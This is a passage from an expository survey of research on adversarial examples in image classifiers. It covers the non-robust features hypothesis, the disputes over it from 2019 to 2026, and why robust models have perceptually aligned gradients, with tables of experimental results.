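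Accuracy on the original test set therefore can't come from this small shift in robust features. The network must have learned fragile patterns, even though it could easily have predicted the training labels from robust features. Robust features also point more strongly to the wrong class when targets are fixed, which may explain why accuracy was lower than with random targets.

Ilyas and colleagues measured both tendencies by scoring the network against the true labels and then against labels shifted by one class. They also built a fixed-target set with perturbations computed on a robust model. Small perturbations rarely change a robust model's prediction, so the images should contain few fragile patterns that predict the target.

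| Model used to compute the perturbations | Matches the true label | Matches the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When fragile patterns were scarce, the new network learned to label dogs "frog", as a person would from the same images. When the patterns were plentiful, it gave the true label far more often than the shifted one. It gave neither label for about 40% of the photographs, perhaps often because the two kinds of evidence pointed to different labels.

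The fixed-target set also helps with a loophole in the definitions. Suppose a feature is the sum of a robust measure of ear shape and a large, fragile term unrelated to the class. The sum counts as useful because of the ears and as non-robust because of the fragile term, even though it contains no useful fragile pattern. If networks relied on such features, a perturbation would reverse only the meaningless term and leave the ears unchanged. A network trained with fixed targets would then associate the ears with the wrong class and fail on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express.

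### Why perturbations transfer

The hypothesis also accounts for the transfer of adversarial examples between models. If fragile patterns predict the classes, two networks trained on different samples of similar images will tend to learn many of the same patterns. A perturbation that reverses these shared patterns for one network also reverses them for the other. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted this in their worked example, where shifting all the weak numbers against the label fools any classifier that has learned to use them.

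The non-robust features hypothesis fits the early findings well. The two halves of Szegedy and colleagues' training digits presumably contained the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the perturbation directions shared by Tramèr and colleagues' networks correspond to non-robust features that both networks use.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the account with five network designs. They trained each design on the relabelled fixed-target CIFAR-10 images computed for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often adversarial images made for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of each design. The designs that reached higher accuracy after training on the relabelled images were also fooled more often. This remained true under a stricter test that counted only cases where the network gave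 the attacker's chosen label.

The correlation rests on only five designs and could have another explanation, since a design that resembles the ResNet-50 may both learn its patterns easily and share some of its defects. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides more convincing evidence. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks trained on these images under their target labels did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. He used this result to show that some adversarial images exploit defects, but it also supports the link between transfer and useful features. When Engstrom and colleagues added his images to their comparison, the new point fell on the same line as the others.

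The account could extend to people. If human vision uses some of the fragile patterns that networks use, perturbations should sway people too, as Elsayed and colleagues found with images of aeroplanes perturbed towards "dog". But the account gives no reason to expect as much transfer to people as to another network. Networks trained on the same kind of image with the same labels are likely to learn the same patterns, whereas people learn to see through eyes, from moving scenes, and while performing other tasks.

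### A human standard of similarity

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Standard training rewards a network for predicting labels, and a fragile pattern can serve that purpose as well as the shape of an ear. The network's answer looks absurd only because people consider the original and perturbed images to be the same picture. The researchers build this judgement into the limit on perturbations, but standard training does not include it. They illustrate the mismatch with a model of two Gaussian clouds of points, in which vulnerability depends on how much the geometry of the data differs from that of the distance measure that limits the attacker.

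On this view, a network can become robust only if its training includes some human assumptions about which differences matter. Adversarial training provides one such assumption, that images within a small distance of each other count as the same, which only crudely approximates human judgement.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" partly because of the muzzle and partly because of a fragile pattern in the fur. An explanation that highlights only the muzzle makes sense to people but leaves out part of the cause. One that includes the pattern is more faithful but may look like noise.

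Some methods make explanations look more natural by smoothing them or favouring realistic images. Ilyas and colleagues warn that this can hide features the network uses. They conclude that better explanations alone cannot make a standard network understandable, and that the training has to change as well.

Mouton and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected how a robust model and a standard model labeled a scan of a right kidney. The robust model's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and changed little when they perturbed the scan, while the standard model's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. A doctor might find the robust model's map more reassuring, but the standard models were more accurate on ordinary scans. Mouton and colleagues consider it unclear which kind of model users would prefer.

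The argument about explanations depends on the claim that people can't make sense of non-robust features, which the definitions leave open. If people can recognise some fragile patterns, perhaps after someone enlarges them or names the class, a faithful explanation could be partly meaningful to them. An explanation could also be given in words. Someone who can't see faint stripes in a photograph could still understand that stripes with a certain spacing are more common in photographs of frogs. The experiments show that networks can learn from such patterns, but they don't identify the patterns, which this kind of explanation would require.

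## Disputes over whether the features are real (2019–2026)

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the non-robust features hypothesis, with replies from Ilyas and his co-authors. Two commentators, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first and rebuilt the relabelled training sets themselves. Both found that a network trained on apparently mislabelled images could classify ordinary photographs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that none of the commentators' replication attempts failed. Later disagreement has been about what the result means.

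### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran asked whether a perturbation could fool one network without containing anything another network could learn from. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class and tends to add real features of that class to the image. For example, an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

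To avoid this, he trained ten extra networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where f is the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ are the extra ones. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. A perturbation that achieves both probably exploits something peculiar to f.

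He tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and used them to build a fixed-target training set. The ℓ2 limit in the table applies to pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Limit | Attack | Fools the attacked network | Same wrong label from a new network | Trained on the relabelled images: matches true label | Trained on the relabelled images: matches shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
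| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call dogs "frog", as a person would from the same pictures. However, his perturbations may still have contained useful patterns for the true class. The second term in the attack's objective rewards evidence for that class, so the attack could have added fragile dog patterns to pictures of dogs, and the new networks would have learned to call those "frog" too.

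Crawford and colleagues later ran a version with random targets, where neither the visible dog nor any added dog pattern predicts the label. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. This is cleaner evidence that such perturbations contain almost no information about their target class.

The table also qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can rely more on fragile patterns than on robust ones. They based it on their fixed-target experiment, in which the new network matched the true label far more often than the shifted one. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication, the network matched the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label only 23.7%. It had still learned fragile patterns, since robust patterns alone would have given it almost no correct answers. But which kind a network relies on more seems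 to depend on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is either all black or all white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. It became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, which required its output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

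He concluded that ordinary attacks find features but that "bugs are abundant as well". His experiments show that these bugs exist, but not how often an ordinary attack exploits them, because he needed ten extra networks to exclude everything else. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results as consistent with their hypothesis.

Nakkiran also pointed out that the original experiment implies a way to mistrain a network using images that look correctly labelled to a person. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place, a dog with faint frog patterns keeps the label "dog", so a network learns to treat frog patterns as a sign of dogs. By symmetry with the fixed-target result, he calculated that the network would give the shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary photographs.

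### How much of the accuracy comes from robust features

Goh measured how much robust features leak into the relabelled training sets. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as the features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate the worst possible perturbation exactly and prove the score's robustness.

He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten numbers. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so robust features leak into that training set. With fixed targets, its accuracy was 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class.

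Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%. The leaked features could therefore account for about a quarter of that network's advantage over the 10% chance level (13.5 of 53.3 percentage points). Goh called his estimate a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network might extract more than a linear one.

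When Ilyas and colleagues computed the random-target perturbations on a robust model, which should leave few fragile patterns to learn, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy at the end of training, down from higher values earlier. Random-target results therefore overstate how much a network can learn from fragile patterns alone, but the fixed-target results do not.

### What a fragile feature might consist of

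Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tried to find out what such features look like. He again used weighted sums of pixels, because their usefulness under attack has a simple formula. If a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a · x over ordinary images, the feature is f(x) = a · x / s. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can shift a · x by at most ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Hence

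usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness − ε‖a‖ / s

A feature is therefore fragile when the images vary little along its direction (s is small), because a small push is then large relative to that variation.

Goh split photographs of trucks and frogs into their main directions of variation and plotted each one. Patterns of fine detail were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single direction was clearly useful and fragile at once, but he could build such features in two ways:

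- **An ensemble** adds up many fragile directions, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Each one predicts almost nothing, but together they are useful. This matches the worked example by Tsipras and colleagues.
- **A contaminated feature** mixes a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one.

Contamination is a problem for the definition because a mixture of directions can count as a useful, non-robust feature even when the attack barely changes the part that predicts the label. Suppose one direction has a usefulness of 0.8 and loses 0.1 under attack, while an unrelated one has no usefulness and can lose 2. An equal mixture of the two, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.57, which falls to about −0.85 under attack.

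Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous. He argued that for any robust feature, one can define a fragile counterpart that matches it on all the data and differs only on other inputs. Every set of images therefore has non-robust features by this definition, so it cannot distinguish one set from another.

Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged the gap but pointed out that contaminated features cannot explain the fixed-target result. The experimental evidence for useful fragile patterns therefore doesn't depend on the definition. Goh thought that finding a definition that separates his two constructions was still an open problem.

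### Patterns in the data or a copy of the first network?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so it still made many mistakes, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

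In another experiment, he used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Wallace regarded both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as forms of distillation, or training a new model to reproduce an existing model's answers. On this view, the wrong labels leak information about the existing model, and the new model partly recovers its function.

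This need not conflict with the hypothesis. The test photographs are new to both networks, so copying the first network's answers improves accuracy only if those answers depend on patterns that also hold in new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argued that distilling features is what their hypothesis describes. They added that the new network can't simply be reproducing the first one's weights, because the experiment also works between networks of different designs.

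In a two-dimensional illustration, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. He then trained a second network only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, and it recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. Random labels contain no pattern that could hold for new points, so the second network had copied part of what the first had memorised. Wallace tested it on the same 32 points, so his illustration lacks the safeguard of the CIFAR-10 experiments, which tested on new photographs.

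Wallace's wrong labels also contain information that the labels in the original experiment do not. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. That label then gives the new network information about frogs. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or by a fixed rule, so information from the first network could enter only through the perturbation. Wallace is right that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations, but his result doesn't show that the original experiment would have worked without them.

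The objection is harder to answer if copying can also transfer robust features. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that enough points labelled by a linear classifier can determine all its weights. A new linear classifier could then recover the weights for both ears and tails and fragile patterns, even from images that look mislabelled. If deep networks behaved the same way, accuracy on ordinary photographs would not show that fragile patterns are sufficient for classification.

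They replied that a deep network can fit its training labels in too many ways to be likely to recover the first network, and cited an unsuccessful attempt to reconstruct a network from its answers to random noise. Their better evidence is Nakkiran's training set, whose labels match the first network's answers almost perfectly. The new network still learned something else, so matching answers are not always enough to recover the first network. This doesn't prove that copying contributes nothing in the ordinary case, because Nakkiran chose perturbations on which other networks disagree with the first.

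Theory suggests that a perturbation contains information about the classes. When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent starting from zero weights, its final weights are a weighted sum of the training images, with positive coefficients for one class and negative coefficients for the other. A perturbation that follows those weights is therefore a faint blend of the training images. Tanay and Griffin had seen such a blend in the weights for 3s and 7s.

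Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer in their 2024 paper *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They concluded that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class information for a new network to generalise. Their proof assumes that the training images, treated as vectors, are mutually perpendicular, which real photographs are not. If the result carries over to larger networks, learning patterns from the data and copying the first network are two stages of one process, in which the first network learns patterns from the photographs and the attack writes them into other images.

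### Useful only for predicting labels?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which a feature is truly useful only if it helps under several methods of learning. One of these is supervised learning, which trains a network to predict labels. The other three use no labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly;
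- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing parts of a picture;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

The researchers trained networks by all four methods on images made with either a robust or a standard model, as in Ilyas and colleagues' filtering experiment. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original photographs. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images made with the robust model and 0.307 for those made with the standard model. Ilyas and colleagues' corresponding scores, from supervised learning alone, were almost equal at 0.854 and 0.823.

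Similarly, perturbations computed on one supervised network fooled supervised networks of other designs but transferred poorly to networks that had learned in a different way, even those of the same design. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning, like backdoors, which are meaningless marks an attacker plants in training images to trigger a label.

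The comparison with a backdoor goes too far because the fragile patterns, unlike a planted mark, occur in ordinary photographs and help a network classify them. The low score also has a simpler explanation. An image made with a standard model may still look like a horse while its label is "ship". A network trained without labels will mostly represent the horse, since nothing in its training favors the faint ship pattern, and the horse is no help to a linear classifier in predicting the label. The patterns can therefore be informative even if a network needs labels to find them.

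The results therefore suggest that the features are real but specific to a task. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as agreement with a label, so they never claimed that the patterns would help fill in missing parts of a picture. But the poor transfer matters for human vision because people, who don't learn to see mainly from labelled photographs, may share fewer of these patterns with a supervised network than another supervised network does.

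*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also questions the theory's claims about robust features. Supervised networks trained on images made with a robust model showed only limited robustness. In one comparison at ε = 4, their accuracy was 14.35% under the kind of attack that Ilyas and colleagues had used and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Networks trained without labels on such images had almost no robustness. The researchers concluded that non-robust features in the data can't be the only cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial images.

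### Separating features from bugs

Nakkiran had shown that both kinds of perturbation exist, and in January 2026 Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each successful perturbation, they calculated how far this average output moved between the original and the perturbed image, then divided that by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes.

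A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it hardly changed their output, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Attacked network | ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.01 | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 |
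|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Robust | 8 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Robust | 16 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Robust | 32 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest perturbations of a standard network but almost disappear at ε = 8, a size that many studies use. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that ordinary attacks tend to alter features once the size limit is large enough.

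The share of bugs at small sizes may be too high. If an image already lies close to the attacked network's decision boundary, slightly shifting a feature that all the networks use could change that network's label while barely moving the copies' output. The score would count this as a bug. It can also count a defect as a feature, because copies with the same design and training data may share the defect. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a spectrum.

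Other tests suggest that the distinction is more than a choice of cutoff. Images perturbed at ε = 16 were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and changed in colour. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of those images went back to their true label.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its errors stay small even if its weights shift slightly, also affected bugs and features differently. At ε = 1, it reduced the share of perturbations scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, compared with 13 for a robust model. Training can therefore remove many of the bugs while leaving the features as fragile as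 before, as Ilyas and colleagues had predicted.

Crawford and colleagues also used the score to examine why training on images made with a robust model produces only partly robust networks. At ε = 8, only 9.6% of successful perturbations of such a network scored below 0.10. Most would have scored low if bugs were the cause, so the network must have learned fragile features again. When the researchers used this network to make another set of images, they looked more like those made with a standard model than those made with a robust one.

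One proposed explanation is that robust features are themselves built from many fragile ones, so a network can find the fragile parts in the images without combining them robustly. If so, the network isn't robust because the set of images failed to transfer the robust features to it, and this isn't evidence that robust features leave a network open to some other weakness.

### Medical scans and misleading photographs

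The leakage that Goh measured may also have affected the medical experiments that Mouton and colleagues published in April 2026. They attribute the accuracy of networks trained on relabelled scans and tissue slides to non-robust features alone, but they used random targets, so some of that accuracy may come from robust features. Repeating the experiments with fixed targets would show whether it does.

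Across the five image sets, robust networks were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate than standard ones on ordinary images, but on most sets they were 8 to 33 points more accurate on corrupted images. The accuracy of networks trained only on the relabelled images fell almost to chance on the corrupted versions, except on the pneumonia set. All the images were 32 × 32 pixels and the corruptions were artificial, so the results may not carry over to full-size scans from a different hospital.

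Fragile patterns may also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust network on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.57%. Only the standard network was right on 10.00%, and only the robust one on 4.28%. The researchers call the photographs that only the robust network got right the jammed set, because they believe fragile patterns misled the standard network.

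To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the jammed photographs, and the standard network then classified 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the photographs that both networks had got right. Fine detail taken from a jammed photograph and added to another picture produced the original wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairings. They conclude that the detail misleads a network only in combination with the shapes in the photograph it came from.

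The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard network gets every jammed photograph wrong by definition, so changing the pictures can only raise its accuracy on them. Many may be borderline cases whose classification almost any disturbance would change. This fits the researchers' finding that cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the jammed set, while others replaced them and kept the set nearly the same size. Two standard networks also disagree about some photographs, and the 4.28% needs to be compared with that rate of disagreement.

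Even if fragile patterns do cause these mistakes, they can still be useful features, because usefulness is an average over many images. A pattern that agrees with the label in most photographs will suggest the wrong label in some. In this comparison, the images that only the standard network classified correctly outnumbered those that only the robust network classified correctly by more than two to one.

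### Which version of the claim survives

Some adversarial perturbations do not work through useful patterns. Nakkiran made perturbations that fool a network almost every time, yet another network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about the target class. His experiment with black and white squares shows that a network can become vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even when its training data contain no non-robust features.

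The claim that some perturbations contain a signal that generalises is well supported. The fixed-target experiment rules out leakage from robust features, and several groups have repeated it. The distillation objection explains how the signal gets from one network to another, but the signal is still useful on new photographs. If Crawford and colleagues' score is roughly right, standard attacks at ε = 8 also usually produce this kind of perturbation.

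Attributing the signal to the data alone is less accurate. The patterns occur in ordinary photographs, but the training method affects which of them a network uses, and an attack can exploit only those. Engstrom and colleagues had already disavowed that claim in 2019, when they wrote that some useful fragile features might be learnable only by certain network designs.

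## Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people (2018–2026)

If the training method affects which patterns a network uses, adversarial training should change the network's input gradients. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, then displayed each network's gradients as pictures in which a pixel stands out if changing it would strongly affect the loss. The only processing was to rescale the values and clip the extremes. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice. This happened even though the perturbations used in training were small. On Restricted ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit was about 1.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

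Tsipras and colleagues then altered images along the gradient, going much further than the perturbations used in training. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, it took on features of another class and could often pass for a member of it. Blending the original with the altered image produced a smooth transition from one class to the other. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, a term introduced by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

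Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust models' gradients look meaningful to people because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image that people are not expected to notice. The network's features should therefore become more like those of human vision. The researchers described their experiments as "only exploratory".

### Recovering and drawing pictures with a robust model

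A gradient shows only what a network responds to near one image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined the network's whole internal description of an image. They altered one image until the values it produced in the last layer before the class scores were as close as possible to those of another, unrelated image. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same procedure to filter their training set.

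With a standard network, the altered image often still looked like the starting image, even when the network's values for it nearly matched those for the target. Two pictures that look completely different to a person can therefore produce almost the same values in the network. With a robust network, the altered image came to resemble the target. This also worked when the starting image was random noise, and when the target belonged to a class the network had never been trained on. The robust network's values must therefore correspond to visible properties that many kinds of object share, not only to those that separate the classes it was trained on.

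A small change to the starting image was enough to match the target's values closely in a standard network, but matching them in a robust network took a change far larger than any perturbation used in training. Even when Engstrom and colleagues kept the change too small for a good match, some recognisable features of the target appeared.

They also altered images to make one of these values as large as possible. In a robust network, raising a given value tended to produce the same recognisable feature whatever the starting image, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs where the value was naturally highest. In a standard network, the altered images usually looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image.

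Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust network to generate new images. Kaur and colleagues, who adopted the method for their own experiments, describe it as fitting a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of a class, drawing a random starting image from it, and following the gradient to raise the score for that class. The starting image is blurry, but it reflects the typical colours and layout of the class, which gives the network some help in drawing the object. The network can also turn a photograph of one class into an image of another without this help.

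### A worked example in two dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how robust training could change the direction of a gradient. Each input belongs to one of two Gaussian clouds of points, with centres at μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier outputs

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

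so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, this means dividing each entry of μ by the variance of that coordinate.

Suppose each input has a wide coordinate with a variance of 1 and a narrow one with a variance of 0.01, and the two classes are centred at μ = (1, 0.3) and −μ. In the wide coordinate, each centre is one standard deviation from zero, so the sign gives the right class 84% of the time. In the narrow coordinate, each centre is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign is right 99.9% of the time. The narrow coordinate is therefore more useful, but it is also much easier to reverse, because a push of 0.6 moves a point from one centre to the other, compared with a push of 2 in the wide coordinate.

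The standard gradient is (1/1, 0.3/0.01) = (1, 30), which points almost entirely along the narrow coordinate. The line between the centres runs along (1, 0.3), about 71 degrees from the gradient. A picture of this gradient would mainly show the narrow coordinate, although the classes are further apart in the wide one.

Robust training behaves roughly as if the data were more spread out than they are. A simple way to approximate this is to add 0.5 to both variances. The gradient becomes (1/1.5, 0.3/0.51), or about (0.67, 0.59), and its angle to the line between the centres falls to about 25 degrees. Accuracy on ordinary inputs drops from 99.9% to 90%, but accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 rises from 6% to 72%.

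The exact result is a little more complicated. For perturbations up to a certain size, Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training still learns the true μ but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix, which adds the same amount in every direction. The number 1/λ is close to zero for tiny perturbations and tends to grow with the limit. If 1/λ is 0.5, the variances in the example become about 1.87 and 0.58, and the angle is about 27 degrees, so the stand-in is a good approximation.

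They prove that the largest angle between the gradient and the line joining the centres, across all choices of μ, is smaller for the robust classifier than for the standard one. The angle need not be smaller for every μ. For example, if the classes differed only in the wide coordinate, both gradients would be parallel to the line.

This model does not include human vision. It counts a gradient as meaningful if it points from one class average to the other. People can make sense of that direction for handwritten 3s and 7s, but probably not for photographs of dogs and cats, whose averages are blurs. The result also depends on how distance is measured. If the narrow coordinate were recorded in units one tenth as large, μ would become (1, 3) and both variances would be 1. The standard gradient would then be (1, 3), exactly along the line between the class averages, although the data had not changed.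 Robust training therefore aligns gradients with the distance used to limit the perturbation. It aligns them with human perception only to the extent that this distance, measured in pixel values, agrees with what people see.

### Whether every robust model has the property

Kaur and colleagues asked whether adversarial training itself produces aligned gradients or whether any method that makes a network robust would do so. They tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of an image:

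smoothed score(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

Here f is an ordinary network trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise, but not on adversarially perturbed images. Because the score is an average, it changes only gradually as the image changes.

Photographs pushed towards random target classes using a smoothed ImageNet network came to look like those classes, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. The changes had an ℓ2 limit of 40 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 26 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. New pictures generated with the smoothed network were also recognisable but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

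With little noise, features of the target class appeared scattered across the picture, while more noise tended to produce a single coherent object. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* mentions that Ross and Doshi-Velez also obtained aligned gradients, by penalising the size of a network's gradient during training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for the smoothing result by showing that the loss used in training with noise yields a term that aligns gradients.

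Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. For each training image x and each class y, they chose a direction g(x, y) that ought to make the image look more like that class. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × sum over classes of [ 1 − cos(gradient for class y, g(x, y)) ]

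The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the same direction as g, and the penalty grows as the gradient turns away. The penalty does not depend on the gradient's length, so the method does not simply penalise large gradients.

Nobody knows the correct direction for g, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the image towards an example of the class: an arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's images, or the most similar image in a sample of the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It is the direction in which the model would move a noisy image to make it look like a photograph of the class, minus the direction that would make it look like a photograph of anything. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks attacked with AutoAttack.

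| Training method | Unperturbed | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
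| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four substitutes made the network much more robust. Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the network harder to fool. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version reached 66.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

Ganz and colleagues concluded that the connection between robustness and meaningful gradients runs in both directions. However, training gradients to point towards one arbitrary picture of a truck worked almost as well as training them to point towards the class average, though a single picture hardly represents what people know about trucks. The robustness may come partly from giving the network a simple, consistent direction to follow, whatever it looks like. Training with smooth targets unrelated to the classes would test this. The effect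 also depended on the network's design. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, the three simple substitutes reached only 14% to 15% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and less than 0.3% under ℓ∞ attack, while the diffusion version reached 61.0% and 22.1%.

### Moving along or away from the surface of realistic images

Tanay and Griffin had pictured realistic images as a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often call this sheet, which may be curved, the data manifold. Moving along it changes one realistic picture into another, for example by turning a dog's head, while moving off it adds something that would not occur in a photograph, such as a pattern of unrelated specks.

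Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed that a model's gradients look meaningful when the model is less sensitive to movement away from the surface than to movement along it. They call this off-manifold robustness and prove that, for small random noise, it is equivalent to the gradient lying nearly along the surface. A small change u alters the output by about gradient · u, so if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the share of its squared effect due to movement away from the surface equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the surface. For example, if the gradient has a length of 4 along the surface and 1 away from it, that share is 1/17, or about 6%.

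A gradient along this surface might still highlight a lawn behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In theory, the gradients of the most accurate possible classifier lie entirely within the signal, because changing the distractor cannot change the correct answer. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie within the signal. The division isn't always possible, because if most photographs of dogs show lawns, the lawn is also evidence for the class.

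Robust training does not distinguish between movement along the surface and movement away from it, so its uneven effect on the two needs an explanation. Srinivas and colleagues point to the ordinary classification loss, which is also part of robust training. A network must respond to some changes along the surface to tell a dog from a cat, so reducing those responses lowers accuracy. Its responses to movement away from the surface don't help it classify the training images, so training can reduce them with little loss of accuracy.

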